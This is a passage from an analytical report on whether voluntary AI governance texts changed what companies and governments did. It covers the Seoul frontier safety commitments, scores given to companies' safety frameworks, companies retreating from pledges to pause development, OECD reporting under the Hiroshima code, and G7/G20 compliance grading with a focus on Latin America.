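The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it set a deadline for publishing a document. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

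Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and nine of the other 17 signatories published one afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that companies had announced more than half of these 12 frameworks in 2025. An early-2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* already listed all 12. The nine therefore published by about the deadline, and no other signatory did so during the rest of the year. This is the best evidence that a voluntary text changed what companies did. But two of the nine, Magic and Nvidia, joined the pledge only after the summit, perhaps because they were about to publish anyway.

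Six of the eight signatories without a full framework had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and urged France's Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral signed the Paris Declaration four months later.

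#### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework satisfies only the simplest part of the Seoul pledge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

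Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although setting that limit was central to the Seoul pledge. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most also left room for judgement about major decisions, such as when to pause development. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

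*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects more broadly that the companies themselves define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. It acknowledges that several companies have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests. Self-supervision can therefore change what companies do, but outsiders have few ways to contest a company's decision.

#### Retreat from the promise to pause

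Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F.

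The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) added that four of the nine companies had not answered the institute's survey, and that Mistral thought the method penalised open models. These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they matter less for the finding on pauses, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

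A company can weaken a promise while being open about it, as Anthropic did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and turned some of its plans into public goals that are not "hard commitments" (Anthropic 2026). It explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and that governments had moved slowly.

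The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic did both. It also said that its policy had led it to build stronger filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, because staff treated the safeguards as a condition of release. This is the company's account of its own conduct, but it describes a plausible way for a voluntary rule to work. However, Anthropic had adopted the policy eight months before Seoul, so the policy was not a result of the summit.

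### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7's code of conduct relies on companies to report how they apply it. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from about 44 organisations. Most came from Japan, the United States, France and Canada. No organisation from Latin America had filed one, although five of the region's governments belong to the group that supports the process.

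The growing total is weak evidence that more frontier developers are taking part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, but Mistral and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that a new version of the system, released in June 2026 (OECD 2026), is meant to attract a wider range of organisations, including those that only use AI. The filers that year included the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school. Ten French organisations reported, after none in 2025, perhaps because France held the G7 presidency and promoted the new version.

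The OECD does not verify the reports and warns that they do not certify compliance with the code, so the count measures only participation. The OECD's analysis of the first reports found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Participants also described internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Both findings depend on what participants chose to report.

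A Latin American bank or ministry that uses a foreign model could now file a report too. Doing so might be useful, because its staff would have to find out what the supplier had tested.

### How governments score

The OECD's reviews of its AI Principles describe the strategies and policies that governments have adopted, largely as governments report them, but do not grade each country on whether it followed the principles. The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto do give grades. For each pledge they assess, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They convert these scores to 100%, 50% and 0%, so an average of 75% could mean that half the members complied fully and half only partially.

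The table shows the results for the three Latin American members of the G20.

| Pledge | Argentina | Brazil | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the G20 AI Principles (2021) | Full | Full | Partial |
| Promote cooperation and talks on AI governance (2023) | Full | Full | Full |
| Work with digital platforms on transparency (2024; not specific to AI) | Partial | Full | None |

The 2021 pledge is the most relevant because it concerned the AI principles directly. *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) gave governments an average compliance score of 73%. For full marks, a government had to take strong action in five areas (research, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation) and give some help to small companies. These areas come from the recommendations to governments, which the G20 had only taken note of in 2019. The analysts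 did not test whether AI systems in each country were fair, safe or open to challenge.

The analysts also counted measures only loosely connected with AI. Argentina's list included a miniature satellite for rural internet access and investment in nanotechnology, and Brazil's included free summer courses on computing. South Korea, by contrast, received a partial score because the analysts found strong action in only one area. It is hard to believe that Argentina was ahead of South Korea in AI policy, so the method probably rewards governments that announce many programmes.

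The 2023 pledge was even easier to keep. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members 100% for promoting cooperation on AI and further talks about its governance. A verbal affirmation could count toward compliance. Argentina's record included joining the Hiroshima Friends Group and the UN's adoption of an AI resolution by consensus, so a government could comply with one voluntary text partly by supporting another. Argentina and Mexico had received only partial scores in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (G20 Research Group, 2024).

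The G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gives Mexico a zero for the 2024 pledge on platforms. The group cautions that such a score does not necessarily mean a government is unwilling to comply, since some policies take several years.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed two of the G7's 2025 AI pledges, one to keep investing in programmes that help small companies adopt AI and one to use AI in energy systems. Members scored 88% for compliance on each, compared with 80% across all 20 pledges in the report. Neither AI pledge deals with safety, and two is a small sample of the about 47 AI commitments G7 leaders made that year, based on Scott's figures in *G7 France*, a guide to the 2026 summit.

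Over the years, G7 members have averaged 74% compliance with digital and AI pledges and 78% with pledges overall, according to *G7 France*, so these results do not show that governments take AI pledges more seriously than others. Rapson and Kirton (2024) give lower figures, 62% for the G7 and 54% for the G20, but they count only the commitments that members fully met.

### Why cause is hard to show

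Governments and companies tend to commit to what they already intend to do. In the G7's pledge on small companies, for example, leaders promised to "sustain" investment in existing programmes, which a government could do by not cancelling them. This tendency may also explain why the first companies to sign the White House commitments did better than those that followed.

A stronger study would record what each government or company did before the text appeared, then compare signatories with similar non-signatories afterwards. Good comparisons are rare because nearly all the large American developers signed the White House commitments and the G20's texts cover all its members. The Seoul pledge comes closest to a fair test because it set a deadline for a result that outsiders could see. Even so, the companies that declined to sign probably differed from the signatories in other ways.

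Vague wording in the commitments makes companies' scores uncertain. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to invent their own criterion for a satisfactory advance in privacy, and a stricter team could give the same company a much lower score. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and that companies report after six months on what they changed.

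Assessments that rely on published documents favour organisations that publish a lot. A large company with a communications department can score better than a small, careful one, and a government with an active press office can look busier than one that quietly enforces an old law. This bias matters in Latin America, where a regulator with few staff may do useful work without announcing it in English or on a ministry's website.

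### A step towards law, or a substitute for it?

Supporters argue that voluntary texts give legislators tested ideas and common wording. For example, the EU adopted the OECD's 2023 definition of AI in its AI Act, so non-binding wording now helps determine which products a binding law covers. But the EU had proposed the law in 2021, before this definition existed, so the definition influenced how the EU wrote the law but not its decision to propose one.

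The companies' safety frameworks had a larger influence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the Seoul pledge called on other developers to do the same. In 2025, the EU's code of practice and California's law both called for such frameworks. According to METR's comparison of the texts, companies had defined dangerous capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. The EU code calls for measurable levels of risk, and California requires large developers to explain how they set and assess their thresholds.

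California also made a company's promise enforceable by the state. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes or risk a fine, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because the developer still writes its own framework, it has a reason to avoid precise promises that it might break, which could work against the aim of the Seoul pledge.

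Binding law may also have achieved more than the pledge did. The Future of Life Institute reported that five companies, including xAI and Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But it found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

Critics reply that voluntary principles let governments and companies postpone legislation. The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, but more than three years later Congress has passed no general AI safety law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The Future of Life Institute also found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their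 companies' positions on legislation.

This history is consistent with the critics' argument that the commitments delayed a law, but proving it would require evidence that Congress would otherwise have passed one. The EU finished its AI Act while the G7 was promoting a voluntary code, and California passed its law after the Seoul pledge. Voluntary texts seem to help legislators who already want to act, and to give others a way to justify not acting.

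In Latin America, domestic politics probably influenced AI law more than the OECD principles did, since the principles were compatible with different outcomes. Argentina and Peru both endorsed them in May 2019. Peru now has binding AI rules, while Argentina has no general AI law and its government opposes one. Brazil and Chile, two other early adherents, are still debating their bills.

### Evidence on the texts of 2026

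Most of the studies ended too early to cover the 2026 texts. The G7 assessment stopped on 1 June, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The AI Opportunity Statement, the Carolina Principles, the Joint Commitment, the Call and the Paris Declaration all came afterwards.

One early test suggests that the older Pax Silica Declaration did little to constrain the US government. Despite the declaration's promise on access for trusted partners, the United States restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

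Some other policy changes came around the time a government joined Pax Silica but have other explanations. In June 2026, the EU joined and finally approved a delay to its rules for high-risk AI. It delayed the rules because technical standards were missing, a problem that began long before it joined. Chile's government filed a lighter AI bill about five months after joining, but President Kast's preference for light regulation could explain both the bill and the decision to join.

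The Paris Declaration is less than a month old, but outsiders will be able to check some of its promises, such as a public repository of evaluation findings. The Joint Commitment will be harder to assess unless companies name their outside evaluators and let them publish.

Compliance with the Carolina Principles may be even harder to assess. The G20 Research Group usually assesses a selection of leaders' pledges over several months to a year, so a score is unlikely before late 2027, even if the leaders adopt the principles in December and the group chooses to assess them. To follow many of the clauses, governments need only act "where appropriate" or consider a factor. For example, a ministry could consider the disadvantages of late adoption at a single private meeting, and outsiders would not know whether this had changed its decision.
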